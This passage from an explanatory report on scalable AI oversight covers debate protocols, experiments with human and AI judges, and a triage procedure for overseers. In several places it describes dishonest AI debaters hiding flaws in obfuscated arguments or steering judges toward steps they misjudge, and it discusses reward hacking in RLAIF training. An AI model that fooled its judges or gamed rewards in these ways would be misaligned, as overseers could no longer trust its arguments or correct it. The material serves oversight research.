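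Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime. She splits this into two claims: the number has no prime factor below some value X, and it has none above X. Bob can prove that the number has factors, so he knows at least one of the two claims is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor. If he guesses, Alice splits that range again, and he has to guess again. After hundreds of rounds they will probably reach a small range that contains no factors, and the judge will rule for Alice. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, but she has replaced the easy question of whether the number is prime with a series of very hard questions about where its factors are.

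Cross-examination would prevent this if Alice had to write out every step, because Bob could read the steps until he found the false one. But checking a 600-digit number by dividing it by every possible factor up to its square root would take about 10³⁰⁰ lines. Obfuscation is a danger when a full argument is too long to write out and the debaters reveal only the parts in dispute.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors, so Bob's failure to find the false step proves little. They worried more about debates on physics problems, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. They chose a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, then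 repeated this many times. If the answer is wrong, ten such claims have only about a 0.1% chance of all being true, but the debater doesn't know which are false, and the opponent may not know either.

Judges could not easily tell these arguments from honest ones, which were also long and could fail because of one bad step. One honest argument already had about 30 parts when it was less than half complete. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one side says any flaw is very unlikely and the other says there is probably one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short enough or because it would stay correct unless it had many errors. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that meet this condition.

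One way to avoid obfuscation is to require the debater to write out the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove that an honest debater with realistic computing power can then defeat a dishonest one with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. To check a whole legal contract, for example, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences. But the method works only if the debater can write an argument detailed enough for people to check every part, and for many hard questions that argument may be far longer than the work the AI system did to find the answer.

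### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to deal with obfuscation without requiring the full argument. Alice still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They continue with that claim, and at the end the judge rules on a claim small enough to settle directly. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probabilities were from the truth and whether they were consistent from round to round.

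Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says Bob's figure is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so she gains nothing on average. The same is true if she says it is too high. To gain on average, Alice would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is, and the proof shows that Bob can match her on average with somewhat more computing power than she has.

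This protects against false arguments but makes some true ones harder to defend. Suppose all ten claims are true and a dishonest Bob wants the judge to reject Alice's conclusion. He can again give each claim a 90% chance and say that exactly one is false. Each probability is off by only 0.1, so Alice gains little by challenging any of them, yet Bob's statements together imply that her conclusion is certainly wrong.

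Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. They express this with a number *ρ*. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion may change with probability at most *ρε*. A conclusion that needs all ten claims to be true has a *ρ* of ten. Suppose instead that an argument concludes a drug works if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is only four, however many studies there are.

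When Alice has no stable way to make her case, the method rejects it even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept more of these false rejections to prevent false passes. They suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step being correct, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a false argument may still succeed on a particular one. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, which can make training difficult. The proof's bound on Bob's computing work rises about eightfold for each extra claim in a split, so Alice can't divide her argument into many parts at once. The first version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

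### Penalising sensitive arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove several of these limits with a simpler method. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can then win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims. Otherwise, he picks one of them at random, with claims that matter more being more likely to be picked, and Alice must defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on the claim they have reached.

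The measure of sensitivity is equivalent to *ρ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, each random choice has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of selecting a false claim. The table applies this bound to 99 published papers that Alice cites to support a conclusion.

| What the conclusion requires | *ρ* | Chance that one random choice finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers are right | 99 | 1 in 99 |
| Most are right, and Alice says 50 are | 50 | 1 in 50 |
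| Most are right, and Alice says 66 are | about 4 | about 1 in 4 |

In the last row, the conclusion can be false only if at least 17 of the 66 papers are wrong, because otherwise 50 or more would still support it. In the middle row, one wrong paper is enough to make the argument fail. Bob could reasonably refuse to continue with that argument, since it relies on 50 uncertain judgements all being correct.

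The chances multiply over several rounds. With three rounds of 99 smaller claims each and a *ρ* of four, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a false claim, and about 190 runs would find one 95% of the time. Checking the entire argument would mean examining 99³ claims (about 970,000). If the conclusion needed every claim to be true, *ρ* would be 99 in each round, and choosing claims at random would save no work.

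Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each individual question, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the claims, even if he doesn't know which of them are false. But Alice must be able to find an argument with low sensitivity and answer every part of it correctly.

They also prove that no other method can do much better under the same conditions. If Bob and the judge can only ask what a person would decide, and can't inspect how the person decides, they need a number of questions roughly proportional to *ρ* multiplied by itself once for each round. So debate offers little more than well-chosen random checks when Bob can't find flaws himself, but it saves far more when he can, as cross-examination assumes.

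### When the judge gets the step wrong

A well-chosen step helps only if the judge evaluates it correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Bob says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and Alice answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They keep narrowing the dispute until the judge can see whether one line follows from the lines before it, even without knowing what the terms mean.

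Outside mathematics, the last step may be harder to judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a judge may lose track of a long debate, or may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond the judge's reasoning. Irving and colleagues also worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Because a debate follows only one path, it may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects, and neither debater may have a reason to defend that premise.

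Such mistakes can be more frequent when an opponent chooses the step. Suppose an argument has a million correct steps and the judge would misjudge 100 of them. Checking a random step would produce a wrong ruling only 0.01% of the time, but a dishonest Bob who knew the judge well could pick one of those 100. A dishonest Alice could also try to put her flaw where the judge would overlook it. If the judge's mistakes are careless slips that could happen at any step, neither debater can exploit them.

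Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges. This helps much less if the judges share a misconception, as with the nine AI judges in the earlier example.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out what happens when a person makes mistakes while checking. It has no opposing debater. One AI system defends a claim, and the person chooses what to check, rejecting the claim if any check fails and accepting it once enough have passed. If *q* is the largest chance that a false claim passes a check done properly, and *c* is the smallest chance that the person does the check properly, then a false claim passes with a probability of at most

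1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This assumes the worst case, in which a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail, just as an AI checker is more likely to wrongly flag a longer argument. A debate in which Bob chooses the only step to check can therefore protect true claims too, provided he can't exploit the judge's weaknesses.

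Several small checks can be better than one large one. In an example from the paper, a person has to confirm the product of two large tables of numbers. If they repeat the whole multiplication, with an assumed 93.8% chance of doing it properly, they could accept a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time. Five quick random checks, each of which would catch a wrong answer at least half the time, reduce this to at most 3.3%, and the person would accept a correct answer at least 91% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for people. If the full multiplication were half as hard as assumed, a person repeating it would accept a wrong answer at most 3.4% of the time and a correct one at least 96.6% of the time, so splitting up the work would no longer be clearly better.

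All these methods order the judge's reading within one dispute, but none determines which disputes to open. If a ruling on one contested step takes five minutes, debating all 10,000 arguments in the running example would take about 830 hours. Because only 1% of the arguments are sound, even a judge who was right 95% of the time would accept about five unsound arguments for each sound one. An overseer would still have to choose which arguments to debate and how carefully to check the ones that win.

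## Do judges reach the truth more often with debate?

Researchers test whether debate helps judges by asking them questions with known answers. They compare how often judges are right after a debate, after hearing a single advocate (consultancy), and with no help.

### Debates about a hidden text

In the first tests, which gave each debater one or two turns, debate did not make judges more accurate. The early successes came from tests with questions about short science-fiction stories. The debaters had the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the text. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right after 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 4% of the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. When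 GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage, with judges right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, partly because GPT-4 rarely found useful quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear result with AI debaters on the same kind of question. A model wrote up to 16 drafts of each turn, and the debater used the one that seemed most persuasive.

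| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In tests with AI judges, the judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The technique used to make them more persuasive, choosing among drafts, also made one-sided political persuasion less truthful in the experiments described earlier. In debates between equally skilled opponents, it helped the side with the right answer more. This probably required the checked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

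### When nothing is hidden

Debaters who have read a hidden text can help the judge by quoting the right passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge lacked the text, and even then the judge did better by reading the text. An overseer can usually read an argument directly, so a judge who reads the material alone is the harder and more relevant comparison.

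Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges were as easily convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices and slightly more of the right ones.

Real overseers often know which answer an AI system favours, and that the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people and a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. Reading both sides helped them when the model was wrong but did not make them more accurate overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

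Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman's team from the first section, in which people with a chat model did better than both the model alone and unaided people. They concluded that participants had probably succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew the answers to and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy will help less as models become able to answer every question their users can.

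### People judging unfamiliar topics

People may also hold beliefs that a debate has to overcome. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, which many already had opinions about. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements on ten science and technology topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the government funded research into such flights and then decided they were not viable. The 507 participants each chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then answered again after a debate or a consultancy.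 Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate was at most about 600 words long.

The main result comes from 92 of the participants. Before the debate, 38 of them (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. The debate led 19 people to correct a mistake and misled four. If debate had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than 0.3% of the time. After Carro and colleagues corrected for the many tests they ran, the p-value was 0.028, still below the usual limit of 0.05. The size of the gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 26 percentage points.

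This group also started unusually low. People who guess wrong the first time will sometimes guess right the second, so a group that starts low through bad luck tends to improve without help. Two other groups are a useful check because they read the same kind of debate and answered again before starting a discussion.

| What participants read | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
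| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Across the three debate groups, 58 people switched to the true statement and 25 to the false one. That is a gain of about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate than 16 and is very unlikely to be due to chance. People were still wrong about four times in ten after the debate, and those who began with a false belief about the general topic did worse. In the debate-only group, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

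After consultancy, in which an advocate argues unopposed, 16 people switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, so accuracy did not improve. People became more confident whether or not the advocate was right. The group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than in the debate-only group (58 to 68).

It is less certain that debate did better than consultancy in this experiment. Finding a significant change in one group but not in another does not show that the two groups differ. The combined debate groups gained about 13 points more than the consultancy group, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The studies by Michael, Khan and others strengthen the case for debate over consultancy because they found a difference in the same direction.

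### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After collecting the answers, they sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Under this rule, if two judges choose one statement with confidences of 40 and 45 and the third chooses the other with 95, the third judge's choice wins by 95 to 85. Both gains had an adjusted p-value of 0.028.

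Most of that rise of nearly 20 points comes from the debate. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three people each judge correctly 59% of the time, roughly the accuracy of one person after a debate, and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be correct 63% of the time. The actual majority votes achieved almost exactly that. Voting added about four points but took three readings instead of one. Weighting the votes by confidence corrected only two more of the 72 groups, which could easily be luck. The groups reuse answers from the people in the table above, so they do not independently confirm the effect of debate.

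Discussion did not improve accuracy. The people who talked in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The researchers who judged safety proposals in *TASTE* agreed more after discussing them, but people can agree more without being right more often.

### AI judges gain less

The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows how six models did when Carro and colleagues let them start from their own beliefs.

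| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, and Gemma, a very small model, did much worse after reading the debate. Still, every model except Gemma was far more accurate after the debate than the human participants were, probably because the facts were in its training data. If a judge already knows nine answers out of ten, a debate can correct only the tenth but could mislead the judge on any of the other nine. All six models are also well behind the best available in late 2026.

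To give the judge models more to learn, the team instructed some of them to start with a false belief about the topic and to give it up if the debate was convincing enough. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The scores may partly reflect how each model interpreted the instructions.

Panels of AI judges were more accurate when the judges differed from one another. In panels of seven different judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Copies tended to join the majority. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer (25.8%) more often than a wrong one (17.7%), while in varied panels of three they gave up a wrong answer (25.8%) more often than a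 right one (18.7%). Requiring three copies to reach a consensus made them less accurate, and raising the number of judges from three to seven brought no reliable improvement. The varied judges differed in both underlying model and assigned personality, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. The team did not test simple voting by varied panels.

### When a critic helps

The debaters in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* choose their own positions. A strong model (the proposer) solves a problem and defends its solution, and a second copy of the model (the critic) decides whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. For comparison, the proposer also defends the same solution without a critic. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge can see each problem in full.

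The main measure was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score. The researchers also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself.

| Strong model and judge | Problems | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
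|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges in these pairs approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to report. These two conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The gain also depends on the set-up. In the first pair, it fell from 14.0 points to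 7.3 with simpler instructions for the judge, and to 3.3 with a stronger judge, which needed less help.

Critics could also mislead judges, most often by approving a wrong solution and rarely by inventing a fault in a right one. Judges who benefited from a critic ended up within three points of the critic's accuracy, which suggests that they seldom corrected its mistakes. When a critic agrees with an argument, an overseer should therefore ask how often that critic misses errors, especially if the critic is a copy of the system that wrote the argument.

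A single critique gave almost all the benefit. When the proposer and critic continued to answer each other, the judge's verdict stayed the same in 94 to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference to one judge and lowered the other's score by 5.6 points.

### Debate in training

Most experiments only test judges on finished debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate for its original purpose, training an AI system. In RLAIF, an AI judge scores a model's answers, and the model is trained to produce answers that score well. Reward hacking happens when the scores keep rising because the model has learned to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task better.

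Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, under a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange, so if six favoured the solution, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never saw the true answers, which the researchers used only to measure what the model had learned.

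| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The difference between the methods later in training matters more than the two extra points. In the baseline, the judge became less reliable and the model's accuracy fell from its peak, even as its rewards kept rising. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without known answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would not know when to stop the baseline training.

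Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison used three training runs without debate and four with it. All the problems were in mathematics, and only the final answer had to be right. Trained debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's errors. The word limit kept the contest balanced but stopped critics from fully explaining a subtle mistake.

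A rebuttal to the critique helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to under 50 words. This fits the finding that rebuttals rarely changed a verdict when the judge could check the critique for itself.

### What the judges never had to do

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which question each judge would see. No judge had more arguments than they had time to examine, or had to decide which ones deserved a debate. Carro's participants judged one short debate each. Khan's judges had 47 questions over four weeks, or about two per working day. None of the studies varied the workload, so they cannot show whether judges are as accurate on their hundredth debate of the week as on their first.

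Most of the questions also had two possible answers, each equally likely to be right, whereas only 80 of the 575 arguments that passed the quick filter in the running example are sound. If each of the 575 went to a debate about whether it is sound, judges who are right 88% of the time, as in Khan's experiment, would accept about 70 of the sound arguments and 59 of the 495 unsound ones, so 54% of the arguments they accept would be sound. Judges who are right 58.6% of the time, as in Carro's, would accept about 47 sound arguments and 205 unsound ones, so only 19% would be sound, which is only slightly more than the 14% from the filter alone.

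The only decision about attention that an experiment left to judges was when to stop. In Michael's study, judges could request another round for a small points penalty. In debates between people, they made about 24 mistakes, about six of them after stopping at one round, before either side could answer the other. These judges could not see the story, so another round could give them new evidence. A judge who has the whole argument and can check it may need only one critique.

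### Findings that bear on triage

Short debates can improve a judgement. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, one of Carro's 600-word debates takes two and a half minutes to read, so reading one for each of the 575 arguments would take about 24 hours, not counting the time a judge needs to think. However, Carro's debates were about single facts, and an argument with dozens of uncertain steps may not fit into 600 words.

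A judge's confidence after a debate can help an overseer decide which verdicts to examine again. When Khan's team set aside verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those rose from 88% to 94%. Out of 100 verdicts, about eight of the 12 mistakes would be among the 35 set aside. In Carro's study, the same threshold raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. Judges can still be overconfident. Michael's judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. Consultancy, in which people hear only one side, raised their confidence without making them more accurate, so an overseer should not rely on how sure they feel afterward.

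If an overseer can assign several judges to an important argument, the evidence favours collecting their verdicts separately over having people discuss the case or having copies of one model agree on a verdict. Discussion did help varied AI judges, but the gain was about six points with seven judges, and the same number of readings could have covered six more arguments.

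## What would a triage procedure for AI oversight look like?

An overseer could combine the methods from earlier sections into one procedure. Nobody has tested the combination, and the support for its parts varies. In the table, "evidence" means somebody has tried the step on a similar task, and "inference" means the step follows from reasoning or from results in a different setting.

| Step | Action | Support |
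|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software groups near-duplicates and keeps the strongest version | Inference |
| 2 | Machines check references, calculations and formal proofs | Evidence |
| 3 | AI judges rank the rest but discard nothing for good | Weak evidence for the ranking, better evidence against letting them reject |
| 4 | The overseer opens debates on the disputes with most at stake | Evidence that debate helps judges, inference about which disputes to choose |
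| 5 | People judge in short sessions with a limit on cases | Inference |
| 6 | The overseer audits a random sample of the rejected arguments | Evidence from legal practice |
| 7 | A sender may appeal once, with new evidence | Inference |

### Before anyone reads

A hundred versions of one argument should take up one place in the queue. Choosing the strongest version is risky, though, because a sender could copy a rival's sound argument, add a flaw and polish the wording until the software ranks the copy higher. It is safer to keep one version from each operator together in that place, so that a reader who finds a flaw in one can turn to the next. An argument that fails a machine check should go back to its sender with the fault named, since even an accurate checker wrongly flags something in many long arguments.

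Ranking can help even when the AI judge is poor. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, models a reader who screens *K* items cheaply and can verify only *B* of them. If *p* is the base rate, the share of verified items that prove worthwhile is at most

*p* + 0.59 √(*JK*/*B*),

where *J* measures in bits how much the screening score reveals. With 10,000 arguments, 200 readings and a base rate of 1%, a score that reveals only a thousandth of a bit could in principle raise the share of sound arguments from 1% to 14%. That is a ceiling, and You shows that the real gain is much smaller unless a few items score far above the rest. As a practical test, the overseer can double the number of arguments screened and see whether the best few improve. The model also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen, while real senders can imitate whatever it rewards.

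The overseer should choose any cut-off before seeing how it performs. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a system that accepts some medical outputs after one run, compares five runs when one is not reliable enough, and leaves the remaining cases to people. The researchers calibrated it on 300 cases and wanted 95% confidence that at least 95% of accepted outputs were right. Searching those cases for the cut-off that accepted the most outputs made performance on new cases considerably worse. When the researchers raised the target to 98%, the system passed more than 85% of cases to people, partly because their formula allows fewer errors under a higher target. If the system accepts half of the 300 cases, the formula allows three errors under the lower target and none under the higher one.

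### Which dispute to open

For each dispute, the overseer can estimate

(chance that examination changes the decision × value of the change) / hours of attention

and start with the highest figure. This rule is an inference from the general theory of decisions, and no experiment has tried it on AI oversight. Suppose an overseer has to decide whether to release a system and faces three disputes. The values are in arbitrary units.

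| Dispute | Chance of changing the decision | Value of the change | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a test for deception use faulty data? | 5% | 2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Does a monitoring tool miss requests in some languages? | 30% | 200 | 3 | 20 |
| Is a reported failure rate 3% or 4%? | 1% | 200 | 1 | 2 |

The monitoring tool comes first, although the stakes are ten times as high for the deception test. The failure rate comes last, even if the reported figure is probably wrong, because the overseer would make the same decision at 3% as at 4%. If the only goal were to reduce uncertainty, the failure rate might have come first.

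Following this order can give a worse result when the overseer can't examine just part of a dispute. If the overseer has exactly ten hours, starting with the monitoring tool leaves too little time for the deception test. The two smaller disputes are worth 62 units together, while the deception test alone is worth 100. An overseer with a tight time limit should therefore compare sets of disputes that fit within it.

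Debate changes the calculation by reducing the hours the judge needs. If cross-examination lets an opponent point to the one doubtful step in the deception test, the judge might need two hours instead of ten. Even if this shallower review has only a 4% chance of changing the decision, its value per hour rises to 40, and the deception test moves to the top of the list.

All these numbers are guesses, and small probabilities are especially hard to guess. If the 5% should have been 2%, fully examining the deception test is worth four units an hour instead of ten. Someone with no stake in the outcome should make the estimates. The overseer should record them and later compare them with how often examinations changed decisions.

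People then judge the disputes. The argument for short sessions is the risk that people will rush, since the studies of nurses and mammogram readers gave little reason to fear that judgement collapses late in a session. A person with ten disputes and time for five may skim all ten. Limiting the number of cases per session and returning the rest to the queue lets the overseer see the shortage of reviewing time.

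### Drawing lots

Even a useful ranking will leave many arguments too close to separate. Research funders have the same difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. Some funders respond with a partial lottery, choosing at random among applications that reviewers have judged good enough. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation among those that draw from every proposal above a minimum standard. For its junior fellowships, the Swiss National Science Foundation uses random selection mainly for proposals near the funding line, according to *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021).

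The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives results from a lottery for small grants in the humanities and social sciences, which began in 2022. Fellows of the academy check each application against a quality threshold. About 60% pass, and a random draw decides which of those get funded. In the 2025–26 round, the academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, so an application that passed had roughly a one in three chance of funding if the pass rate was still about 60%.

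The number of applicants rose by about 70% during the trial. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of awards stayed two points below their share of applications, so the change seems to come mostly from who applied. The trial had no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed to both increases. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research the grants paid for.

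A New Zealand funding lottery has produced some evidence of that kind. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 shortlisted health researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. The study was too small to settle much, since the plausible range for publications ran from a third fewer to 39% more. But because chance had chosen the winners, the comparison was fairer than most comparisons of funded and rejected applicants. An overseer who picked borderline arguments by lot would likewise get a fair estimate of how good the borderline group is.

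A lottery that gives everything above a threshold an equal chance can pick a weak proposal over a clearly better one. If only a narrow band enters the draw, small score differences near its edges matter too much. Using real data from two conferences and the Swiss funder, *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs. It proposes making the chance of selection change gradually with the scores. An overseer who can read 200 arguments might read the 150 top-ranked ones, draw 30 from the next 300 with chances that fall steadily down the list, and use the last 20 readings to audit everything else.

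AI senders create a further problem for a lottery because they can submit many versions of the same argument. If each entry has a 10% chance of being drawn, a sender with 50 versions has a 99.5% chance of having at least one drawn. The procedure should therefore group near-duplicates before the draw and limit the number of entries from each operator.

### Auditing the rejected

Lawyers already audit large piles of rejected text. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and software often decides which ones people will read. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* describes the elusion test, which checks a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over. A 2023 court order published by FindLaw required the company Deal Genius to run one. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically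 Stored Information (ESI)* sets default samples of 1,200 or 6,000 excluded documents, depending on how they were excluded. It also warns that when relevant documents are extremely rare, no manageable sample may be large enough.

In the running example, the filter rejects 9,425 arguments, 20 of them sound. A random audit of 300 rejected arguments would find 0.6 sound ones on average, and 52% of the time it would find none. If it found none, the overseer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 94 of the rejected arguments (1%) are sound. The filter passed 80 sound arguments, so as far as the overseer can tell, it could still be rejecting more than half of all the sound arguments.

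The percentage of rejected arguments that are sound can be falsely reassuring. Here it is only about 0.2%, yet the filter has rejected a fifth of all the sound arguments. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* makes a similar point about lawsuits, where sampling only the unread documents can make a search seem to have found more of the relevant material than it has.

Auditing more heavily near the cut-off should help if the ranking contains any information. From 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, Wang selected those with the highest average scores, choosing a number equal to 10% of the accepted papers. Among the roughly 70% of papers with citation records, the selected papers' average citation rank was 6.6 percentile points higher than a random draw's. Suppose 12 of the 20 sound arguments are among the 1,000 rejected arguments closest to the cut-off.

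| Audit | Sound arguments found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 0.6 | 52% |
| 200 near the cut-off, 100 elsewhere | 2.5 | 6% |
| 1,200 at random | 2.5 | 7% |

Concentrating the audit near the cut-off achieves as much here as reading four times as many arguments at random. The audit read one in five arguments near the cut-off and one in 84 elsewhere, so to estimate the total, the overseer counts each sound argument found near the cut-off as five and each one found elsewhere as 84. The audit still needs those 100 readings from elsewhere because an AI judge may put an unusual sound argument near the bottom, where an audit confined to the cut-off would miss it.

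Planting arguments already known to be sound takes even less work, because nobody has to read 300 rejected arguments. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019) describe the equivalent for lawyers, who test their software on documents they know to be relevant. If an overseer plants 50 sound arguments and the filter rejects 10, the estimated false rejection rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 34%. The estimate is more reliable the more closely the planted arguments resemble real ones.

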